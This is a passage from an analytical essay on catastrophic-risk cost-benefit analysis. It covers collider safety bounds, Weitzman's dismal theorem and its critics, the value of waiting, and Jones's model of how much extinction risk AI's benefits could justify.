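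The larger doubt is about Posner's probability. Every Harvard physicist the Crimson consulted rejected his calculations. Under Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of 1 in a trillion a year, the expected cost over ten years is at most $780,000 even at a VSL of $13 million, so RHIC easily passes a cost-benefit test. Using that VSL instead of Posner's value per life multiplies the expected cost by 130, but using the bound instead of his probability divides it by 10,000.

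### Kent's comparison with other safety standards

Kent argues without putting a monetary value on life. He thinks the US government would clearly not have allowed RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, for instance through some radiation hazard. If society is at all averse to risk, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, so the bound from the stars is not reassuring on its own. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived that bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But agencies also multiply a risk by a population when they count the statistical lives that a pollution rule saves.

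Kent then compares the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing risk until the people most exposed faced less than a 1 in a million chance a year of serious harm. Kent takes a typical accident to kill about five people. That allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year, and the matching limit for a disaster that kills everyone is

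0.000005 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵, or 1 in a quadrillion a year

This step is open to challenge. The Board's figure limits the risk to each person, and by that measure RHIC is very safe, because even the bound from the stars gives each person a yearly risk of only 1 in 500 million. Kent gets his much stricter number by turning an individual limit into a limit on total deaths. Societal-risk criteria already do that job, and extending those from nuclear and industrial safety to six billion deaths gives different answers again:

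| Standard | Highest acceptable yearly chance of killing six billion people |
|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in 1 million |
| "Asteroid test": no more than the natural risk from asteroids | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Break-even at a $13 million VSL and $10 million a year of benefit | 1 in 8 billion |
| One expected death in ten years | 1 in 60 billion |
| British societal-risk criterion, extended in proportion | 1 in 600 billion |
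| Kent's comparison with nuclear waste | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Dutch nuclear rule, extended | 1 in 4 × 10²² |

The bound derived from the stars meets only the first of these standards. The standards differ by more than sixteen orders of magnitude because they extend rules far beyond the accidents those rules were written for. Still, every standard that counts total deaths sets a limit below the bound.

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the asteroid test as a possible justification. Kent finds it unconvincing, because an unavoidable natural risk does not normally excuse imposing an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everybody dies eventually.

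Kent takes more seriously the objection that his comparison ignores benefits. RHIC might lead, in some unforeseeable way, to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could well exceed 1 in a quadrillion. Much larger potential benefits could justify more risk, which is the idea behind Charles Jones's extinction cutoffs for AI. Kent replies that Brookhaven defended RHIC by arguing that the risk was negligible, and never argued that the benefits outweighed it.

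He recommends agreeing on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and including experts with no stake in it. Courts have not set such limits. Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit to stop the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, and that no case had reached a ruling on whether the danger was real.

### Whether future generations count

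All of these figures count only people alive at the time. Extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later. Kent makes a rough estimate by assuming that ten billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years:

10 billion × (1 billion years ÷ 100 years) = 10¹⁷ lives

That is about ten million times the present population, so his limit tightens from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10²² a year. By the same count, Tegmark and Bostrom's 1 in a trillion amounts to 100,000 expected lives lost each year.

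In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued for counting these lives. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends a history that may have barely begun. Most people think the opposite. Kent poses nearly the same question and accepts that people who see no great difference between killing almost everyone and killing everyone will reject this part of his case.

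People who leave future generations out of the count can argue that harm needs a victim. Someone who is never born does not miss life, and nobody is worse off for their absence. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the loss of future generations does not make it worse. But if possible people don't count, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain only suffering.

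Kent's number could also distort other decisions. Valuing human survival so highly tends to overshadow any concern for individual people, according to a post about the LHC on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, a 1 in a trillion reduction in extinction risk outweighs saving 99,000 people for certain. The number also magnifies benefits. If RHIC had a 1 in a trillion chance of leading to a discovery that averts extinction, that chance would be worth 100,000 lives, and the decision would depend on which of two unmeasurable probabilities was larger.

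A VSL does not settle this dispute, because it counts future people only as far as living people would pay for their sake. An analyst who adds future lives separately must decide whether to discount them, and that choice decides nearly everything. Kent's assumptions imply 100 million new lives a year. Discounted at 2% a year, as in the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, they come to

100 million ÷ 0.02 = 5 billion lives

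Discounted future lives are together worth slightly less than the six billion people alive in 2003, so counting them roughly doubles the loss. Counting them without discounting multiplies the loss by more than ten million.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated probability of 1 in a billion is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

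P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose that a safety report calculates a 1 in a billion risk. The report looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, a disaster is still very unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.001 in a million

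The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. With a VSL of $13 million and six billion people, the expected cost rises from $78 million to $78 billion, so an experiment worth $100 million is no longer worth more than its expected cost.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The argument by Dar and colleagues takes about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000. Physicists have also been badly wrong when the stakes were high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo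 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its safety case.

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely disaster is if the argument is unsound, which is the formula's main weakness. The Earth could be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed, and someone who thinks strangelets are absurd might put this chance at 1 in a billion, which would make the second term negligible. The formula therefore doesn't establish that colliders are dangerous, but it does show that anyone who claims a tiny probability of disaster also needs a reason to think disaster would be unlikely even if their main argument failed.

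Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply their formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

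The remedy is a second, independent argument. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for this, since each of their arguments guards against the failure of the previous one. The arguments share some physics, though, so one mistake could weaken several of them, and multiplying their chances of failure would understate the chance that they all fail.

For AI, the effect of a hidden flaw in the developer's argument depends on how small a risk the developer claims. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If a developer's own estimate is 1 in 10, a hidden flaw barely changes it. But suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the risk is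 about 1 in 10,000, ten times the threshold. A second, fully independent argument of the same quality would reduce the risk to about 1 in a million, which is within the threshold.

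## Extreme climate change: when the expected loss may have no upper bound

Climate scientists can't argue that very severe warming is extremely improbable, as physicists could for a collider disaster. Nobody knows how much damage such warming would do, either. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that in such conditions a standard cost-benefit analysis can give an infinite expected loss, a result he called the dismal theorem. An infinite loss would make the break-even probability zero, so any activity that added at all to the danger would fail the test.

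### From uncertain warming to an infinite loss

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, without ruling out much higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of the estimates in 22 studies the panel had cited, and inferred a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Because warming may also release methane from thawing permafrost, he raised these figures to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called the results "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The panel narrowed its likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C in 2021, but the theorem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It has three steps.

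**Uncertainty fattens the tail.** In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes falls faster than exponentially, which statisticians call a thin tail. But an economist has to estimate the curve's width from limited data, and the true width may be greater than the estimate. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. With ten observations, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average is roughly 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the width were known. More data makes the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite amount of data.

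**An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer.** Economists commonly assume that its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a typical choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1% of today's level. As consumption approaches zero, this value grows without limit.

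**The value eventually grows faster than the probability falls.** The expected value of a future dollar is the sum of its values in all possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Each time consumption falls by another factor of ten, the dollar's value rises a hundredfold. Suppose the probability of an outcome is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the number of tenfold drops. Going from one drop to two makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely, but going from two to three makes it only 58 times less likely, and from three to four only 18 times. Beyond the second drop, the weighted values keep growing, so their sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

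The economist Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares the two kinds of tail in a deliberately simple model. Warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. This is far harsher than the 19% loss in a leading climate model. He sets both distributions to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C:

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
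|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |
| Expected value of an extra dollar (η = 2) | 13 | Infinite |

Pindyck knows of no data that would show which distribution is right.

### A value of statistical life for civilisation

Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption could not fall. He derived this floor from a "VSL-like parameter", λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. He put the VSL for an individual at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. He thought λ should be much higher for civilisation, or life on Earth, and used 1,000 as an example.

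With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). Putting that floor into Pindyck's model shows how much depends on λ:

| λ | Lowest possible consumption | Expected value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

With a thin tail, any λ above about 10 gives almost the same answer, whereas with a fat tail the answer keeps rising with λ. The bottom rows only illustrate the mathematics, because they require physically absurd warming of 100°C and 1,000°C. A model with harsher damages would reach the same floors at lower temperatures.

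The parameter λ matters even when the probability of disaster is known. In Weitzman's model with η at 2, the largest share of consumption that society would pay to remove a probability q of destruction is

qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

At a probability of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, this comes to 83%, the figure that Weitzman gives. The same model also yields a break-even probability for a technology that would make everyone 10% richer:

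| λ | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk, at a constant rate | Most that society would pay | Break-even probability for a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% of consumption | 33% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 500% | 83% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000% | 98% | 1 in 110,000 |

The second column multiplies the risk by λ, as agencies do with an ordinary VSL, and the result soon exceeds society's total resources. The third column keeps the figure within those resources. A regulator would need the break-even probability to set a threshold, and that probability falls by a factor of ten each time λ rises tenfold.

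No employer pays workers extra for accepting a risk to civilisation, so λ can't be estimated from wages, and surveys are already unreliable for much smaller risks. Weitzman hoped, at best, to estimate λ to within a factor of ten. Whether λ should also include the loss of future generations is a separate moral question, and the answer could change λ by far more than that.

### Objections from Nordhaus and Pindyck

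William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, criticizes the assumption that losses grow without limit as consumption nears zero. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them is extremely expensive. Pindyck agrees that the value of an extra dollar must have a ceiling, and suggests basing that ceiling on the VSL or some multiple of it.

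Pindyck points out that once there is a ceiling, a fat tail need not justify a stronger policy than a thin one. In the top row of the table with the floors, the thin tail gives the higher figure because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. The case for a policy depends on the whole distribution and the damage at each point in it.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is long enough for the theorem to hold. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. This relationship overstates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so he uses it to set an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity. Any firm limit makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman replies that limiting the temperature doesn't limit the damage. Economists usually fit a damage formula to small amounts of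 warming and then extend it to larger ones. If 2.5°C of warming costs 2.5% of consumption, the usual formula implies that 20°C would leave 38% of consumption, while the formula Weitzman prefers implies that it would leave 20%. Nobody can test which formula is right, because nobody has observed an economy at such temperatures.

Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to find out how fat the tail of economic disasters is. The worst was an 89% fall in Liberia during its civil war. He concluded that very large falls are too rare for the theorem to apply unless people are much more averse to risk than economists normally find. But his estimate of the tail for the most severe disasters, 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, is so imprecise that by his own condition the theorem could hold at an η of 2. Liberia is also a limited guide to a collapse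 of every country at once, because it could still trade with functioning countries and receive aid from them.

His most useful objection for anyone setting thresholds is that an infinite expected loss can't guide a government's choices unless those choices change the loss. If no available measure can stop the worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every option and don't help a government choose between them. An AI regulator would likewise need to know how much a particular release changes the risk, as well as how bad the outcome would be.

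In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that society would not pay all its income. He argued that replacing infinity with a finite number doesn't solve the practical problem, because the answer still depends on obscure choices about where to cut off the tail. He also argued that a policymaker who considers the thin-tailed and fat-tailed models equally likely should lean towards the fat-tailed one, since wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm. Similarly, a homeowner who hears conflicting expert advice about fire insurance doesn't decide by tossing a coin. In the symposium where the three economists published their positions, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

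The critics are right that the infinity comes from a formula chosen for convenience, and it gives no reason to ban everything that might contribute to a catastrophe. But Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds, and it is a more serious problem for a VSL-based threshold than the infinity is. With a fat tail, raising λ from 20 to 1,000 multiplies the expected value of a dollar by 14, and neither value of λ is obviously unreasonable.

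Nordhaus worried that accepting the theorem would leave people paralysed by an endless list of possible disasters. Weitzman thought the list was short. It included engineered organisms, pandemics, asteroids, strangelets and "runaway computer systems", and he considered climate change the most worrying. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a giant asteroid strike is about 10,000 times less likely over two centuries than extreme warming, to which Weitzman gave a 1% chance. AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids, because we lack comparable evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

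### Catastrophes that compete for the same money

A society that faces several catastrophes can't pay most of its income to avoid each one. Pindyck gives the example of twelve catastrophes, each worth 10% of national income to prevent when considered alone. Paying that much for each would take 120% of national income.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, work out which ones a society should prevent. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing a disaster costs 35% of consumption both now and then. If only one disaster threatened, people would pay up to 33% to prevent it, so it would not be worth the cost. The presence of the second raises that to 40%, because people who may become poor anyway value what they have left more highly. Each disaster now passes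 a cost-benefit test on its own. But preventing both is a mistake:

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Loss of welfare (1/now + 1/later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 5.00 |
| One | 65% | 32.5% | 4.62 |
| Both | 42% | 42% | 4.73 |

People would pay 60% to prevent both disasters, not 80%. After they have given up 40% to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than its cost of 35%. Preventing the largest disaster first isn't always right either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which society does best by preventing only the two smaller ones.

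These results apply only when the costs are large compared with the economy, or when many small projects add up to a large cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a single dam and would work for a $100 million safeguard on an AI model. It could fail for a long halt to AI development that cost several per cent of world output, especially if governments were also spending heavily on pandemics and climate change. Governments would then have to choose these policies together, and the acceptable risk from AI would depend on what else they were paying for.

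The 2015 model counts lost consumption but not deaths, as Martin and Pindyck (2017) acknowledged in the slides for *Death and Destruction*. Their *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), published in a journal in 2021, adds deaths and values them with the VSL. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that death takes everything from some people, while a fall in consumption is a small loss spread across everyone. The difference can be large. Discounted at 3% a year, a permanent 3% fall in everyone's consumption is equivalent to losing one year's consumption. If 3% of people die instead, and each death counts as 100 years of consumption, the loss is three years' worth.

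Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up 10% or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics. Part of that figure comes from the risk of economic collapse, because pandemics and recessions each make it more valuable to avoid the other. An analyst who only multiplies expected deaths by a fixed VSL will miss that part.

### The value of waiting

All the calculations so far assume that society decides once, using what it knows today. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building over a wilderness. If people will know more later, going ahead now has an added drawback, because they won't be able to act on what they learn. This is true even for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk.

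Take the first section's example of an AI model worth $13 billion that might cause a disaster killing a million people, a loss of $13 trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, the probability of disaster after release is 1 in 200, and otherwise it is zero. The overall probability is therefore 1 in 2,000. The break-even point is 1 in 1,000, so the model passes:

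release now: $13 billion − $6.5 billion = $6.5 billion

Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce its value to $12 billion. The developer would release it only if the tests showed it was safe, which has a 90% chance:

wait a year: 0.9 × $12 billion = $10.8 billion

Waiting is better by $4.3 billion, even though immediate release passed the break-even test. That test compares releasing the model now with never releasing it, and leaves out the option of deciding later. When that option is included, immediate release is best only if the overall probability of disaster is below about 1 in 10,600, which is less than a tenth of the break-even probability. Both calculations use the same VSL.

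Waiting would still be worth about $8.2 billion if the tests missed half of all dangerous models. But if they revealed nothing, the developer would lose $1 billion by waiting and gain no safety. Even with perfect tests, immediate release becomes the better choice if waiting costs more than about $5.8 billion, for instance because the model would have sped up the development of medicines. The deaths of patients during the delay would also be irreversible.

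Climate economists disagree about which of two irreversible losses matters more. Pindyck notes that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours waiting, while the lasting effect of carbon dioxide favours cutting emissions now. Some critics of the dismal theorem, including Nordhaus, rely on governments changing course if warming turns out badly. Weitzman replied that by the time people learned they were heading for disaster, it might be too late to avoid it, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years.

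For AI, the answer depends partly on how a developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it, so the company can learn from a limited release and correct mistakes. Once a company publishes the weights, other people can keep copies indefinitely. A threshold based on the value of waiting would therefore be stricter for published weights, even if the two kinds of release had the same estimated probability of disaster.

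### Acemoglu and Lensman on adopting AI gradually

Some risks of a technology become visible only when people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to technologies such as generative AI, which could speed up growth in many industries but could cause serious harm through misuse. In their model, society learns about the risks over time and decides how quickly each industry should adopt the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

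One of their results seems backwards. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a technology yields $1 billion this year and $4 billion later. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case adopting it now causes later damage worth three times the later benefit. Waiting a year reveals whether it is harmful.

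| Later benefit | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 1 + 4 − 0.1 × 12 = $3.8 billion | 0.9 × 4 = $3.6 billion |
| $10 billion | 1 + 10 − 0.1 × 30 = $8 billion | 0.9 × 10 = $9 billion |

When the later benefit is larger, the damage is larger too, but waiting still costs only this year's $1 billion. The high value of AI can therefore be a reason for delay rather than against it, if the damage grows with the benefits and people learn something useful while they wait.

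In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage they cause. The paper finds that regulating every industry alike helps but generally can't fully correct this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best results might come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries. This differs from setting a single risk threshold for each AI model, since the same one might be acceptable in one industry years before another. A regulator using this approach would still have to value the damage, including any deaths, and estimate how quickly people would learn about the risks.

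## Jones's growth model: how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify

Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the VSL to calculate how high a risk of human extinction the benefits of AI could justify. This is the most direct attempt so far to derive an acceptable level of AI risk from the VSL. His answers range from under 1% to over 99% depending on his other assumptions, even though he uses the same VSL throughout. The journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

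### The value of a year of life

Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes everyone about 10% richer for good, but it also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Extinction costs six times a year's consumption for every year of life lost, and growth adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every year that remains. The first year of use therefore breaks even when

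probability of extinction × 6 = 10%

which is a probability of about 1 in 60. The size of the population and the discount rate cancel, because they affect both sides equally.

The break-even probability then falls with each further year of use, because richer people value their lives more highly relative to their consumption. How fast it falls depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion as the η in the climate models. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds much less than the one before. With a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, Jones finds the following:

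| γ | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, which is above 1 in 60, society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ in the table.

### Deriving the extinction cutoff

Jones's fuller model has a single decision. Society either never uses the AI or adopts it for good, and adoption carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at once. Let U stand for total future welfare, with death counting as zero. Adoption raises expected welfare if

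(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The extinction cutoff, δ*, is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

To calculate U, Jones needs a formula for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. When γ is 2, the formula is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The VSL supplies the 7, because a year at today's consumption has to be worth 6. He then adds up all future years, discounting them at 2%. Half of that is impatience, less an allowance for births, and the other half is a yearly death rate of 1%. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and with AI by 10%:

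U(without AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

U(with AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone had unlimited consumption from the start. The amount subtracted is what people lose by consuming less than that, and faster growth makes it smaller.

Jones repeats the calculation for an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately, an extreme version of what some people call the singularity, and for one that also halves the death rate:

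| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The cutoff drops sharply between the first two rows because, with a γ of 2, extra consumption soon adds little to people's lives. A year of life at today's consumption already provides 6 units of utility out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve it by only a sixth. For the same reason, infinite consumption barely raises the cutoff above its level at 10% growth. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and Jones shows that under it, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain death. He finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

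Halving mortality has a large effect because it adds years of life, which do not lose value in the model as people get more of them. Life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, which raises the discounted total of future life by a third. Accepting a 25% risk of losing everything for that gain would break even. At a γ of 2, an AI that halved mortality without speeding up growth would have a cutoff of about 26%, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from lower mortality.

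### Lower discounting and larger populations

Giving more weight to the future can move the cutoff in either direction. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points in the infinite-consumption case. If mortality stays the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a γ of 3. Ordinary growth would eventually make people rich, so a patient society has less reason to accept a risk of extinction to get there sooner.

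If the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to about 91% at either value of γ. The combined rate of discounting and death falls from 0.55% a year without AI to 0.05% with it, which makes the future eleven times as valuable. Much of that extra value comes from people who do not yet exist, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a variant where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and the cutoff without discounting is 50%. A VSL gives no basis for counting additional future people this way.

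The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, points out that an AI able to double lifespans could presumably change birth rates too. If it raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%, and with fast enough population growth, even certain extinction is acceptable under the formula. If extra people count for less as the population grows, the 52% falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value declines. By harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25%, so going ahead would be justified under all of these versions except the one with the 8% limit.

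### Why the same VSL allows such different cutoffs

The VSL fixes how people trade money against risk at today's income. It leaves open how much they would gain from being ten or a hundred times richer. Here is the value of a year of life under Jones's formulas, in units of today's yearly consumption:

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
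| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

The three columns differ only at incomes that no worker has. At today's average income, people in all three would demand the same extra pay for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at work, so an economist could not use their wages to tell them apart.

Changing the VSL makes less difference. At a γ of 2, doubling it lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.6% with 10% growth, and from 29% to 27% if mortality also halves. The second change is small because most of the gain and all of the loss are years of life, so the value placed on a year almost cancels out.

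Evidence on how the VSL rises with income would help to estimate γ. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by about (γ + 1/6)%. Applied to this model, HHS's assumption that the VSL rises in proportion to earnings would imply a γ of about 0.83, which makes the cutoff 80% at 10% growth. HHS chose the assumption for modest rises in earnings over a few decades, so it isn't official support for an 80% risk of extinction. But a regulator who extended current VSL practice to very high incomes would get a much laxer threshold than Jones gets with a γ of 2 or 3.

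Other evidence on risk aversion suggests higher values of γ. According to harsimony, measured values are around 1.5, which would give a cutoff of about 10%. Those measurements also come from ordinary decisions about money and work.

### Waiting, and deciding more than once

Jones acknowledges that his model has no option to delay AI or to spend money on making it safer. His cutoff comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it leaves out the value of waiting.

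Omitting the option to wait matters a great deal when growth is the only benefit. Suppose that γ is 2, the AI would bring 10% growth, and the risk of extinction is 4%. Adoption is worthwhile in the model because the risk is below the cutoff of 4.9%. But waiting a year would be better still if it reduced the risk to just 3.8%, because a year without fast growth harms people less than an extra 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. If the AI would also halve mortality, some people it might have saved would die during the delay, so waiting would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk to about 3.4% or less.

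Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds pauses to Jones's simpler model, along with 2% growth in years when the AI is off. This growth weakens the case for AI, and in the most affected case it cuts the best length of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden found that a six-month pause was worthwhile only when risk aversion was low, and then only if the discount rate was also low or the pause removed 10% of the yearly risk rather than 5%. These results are less favourable to waiting than the example above, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the best length of pause, and pausing is worthwhile in some additional settings when the code is corrected. Jones has since modelled safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

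A regulator would also face this decision for every powerful new model. harsimony asks what would happen to a society that applied such cutoffs at several turning points. Ten releases that each carried a 4.9% risk would together have about a 40% chance of causing extinction. Reusing the 4.9% cutoff would be a mistake, because once the first release has raised growth to 10%, later releases can add at most the gain from 10% growth to infinite consumption. That gain justifies a further risk of only 2.4%. If the regulator recalculates the cutoff each time, the combined risk justified by growth alone never exceeds 7.1%. Most proposals for AI instead set a fixed threshold for each model, which does not limit the combined risk.

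### Unequal shares

Every person in the model has average American consumption and receives the same gain, but Jones also discusses how people on different incomes would see the gamble. At a γ of 2, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% for someone who consumes half the American average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. The model implies that poor countries should tolerate more extinction risk than rich ones, provided they get the growth.

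The gains from AI might not reach everyone. If half the population got 10% growth and the other half got no extra growth, society's overall cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, while the cutoff for people who gained nothing would be zero. A 2% risk would still pass a cost-benefit test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

The people who make the decision may also accept more risk than everyone else would. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that very risk-tolerant AI entrepreneurs may take gambles that the average person would refuse. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers would accept more risk than is best for humanity.

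### Treating extinction like many separate deaths

Jones concedes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of people dying for certain, because each person faces the same risk either way. He adds that many people would disagree and that their view could justify lower cutoffs.

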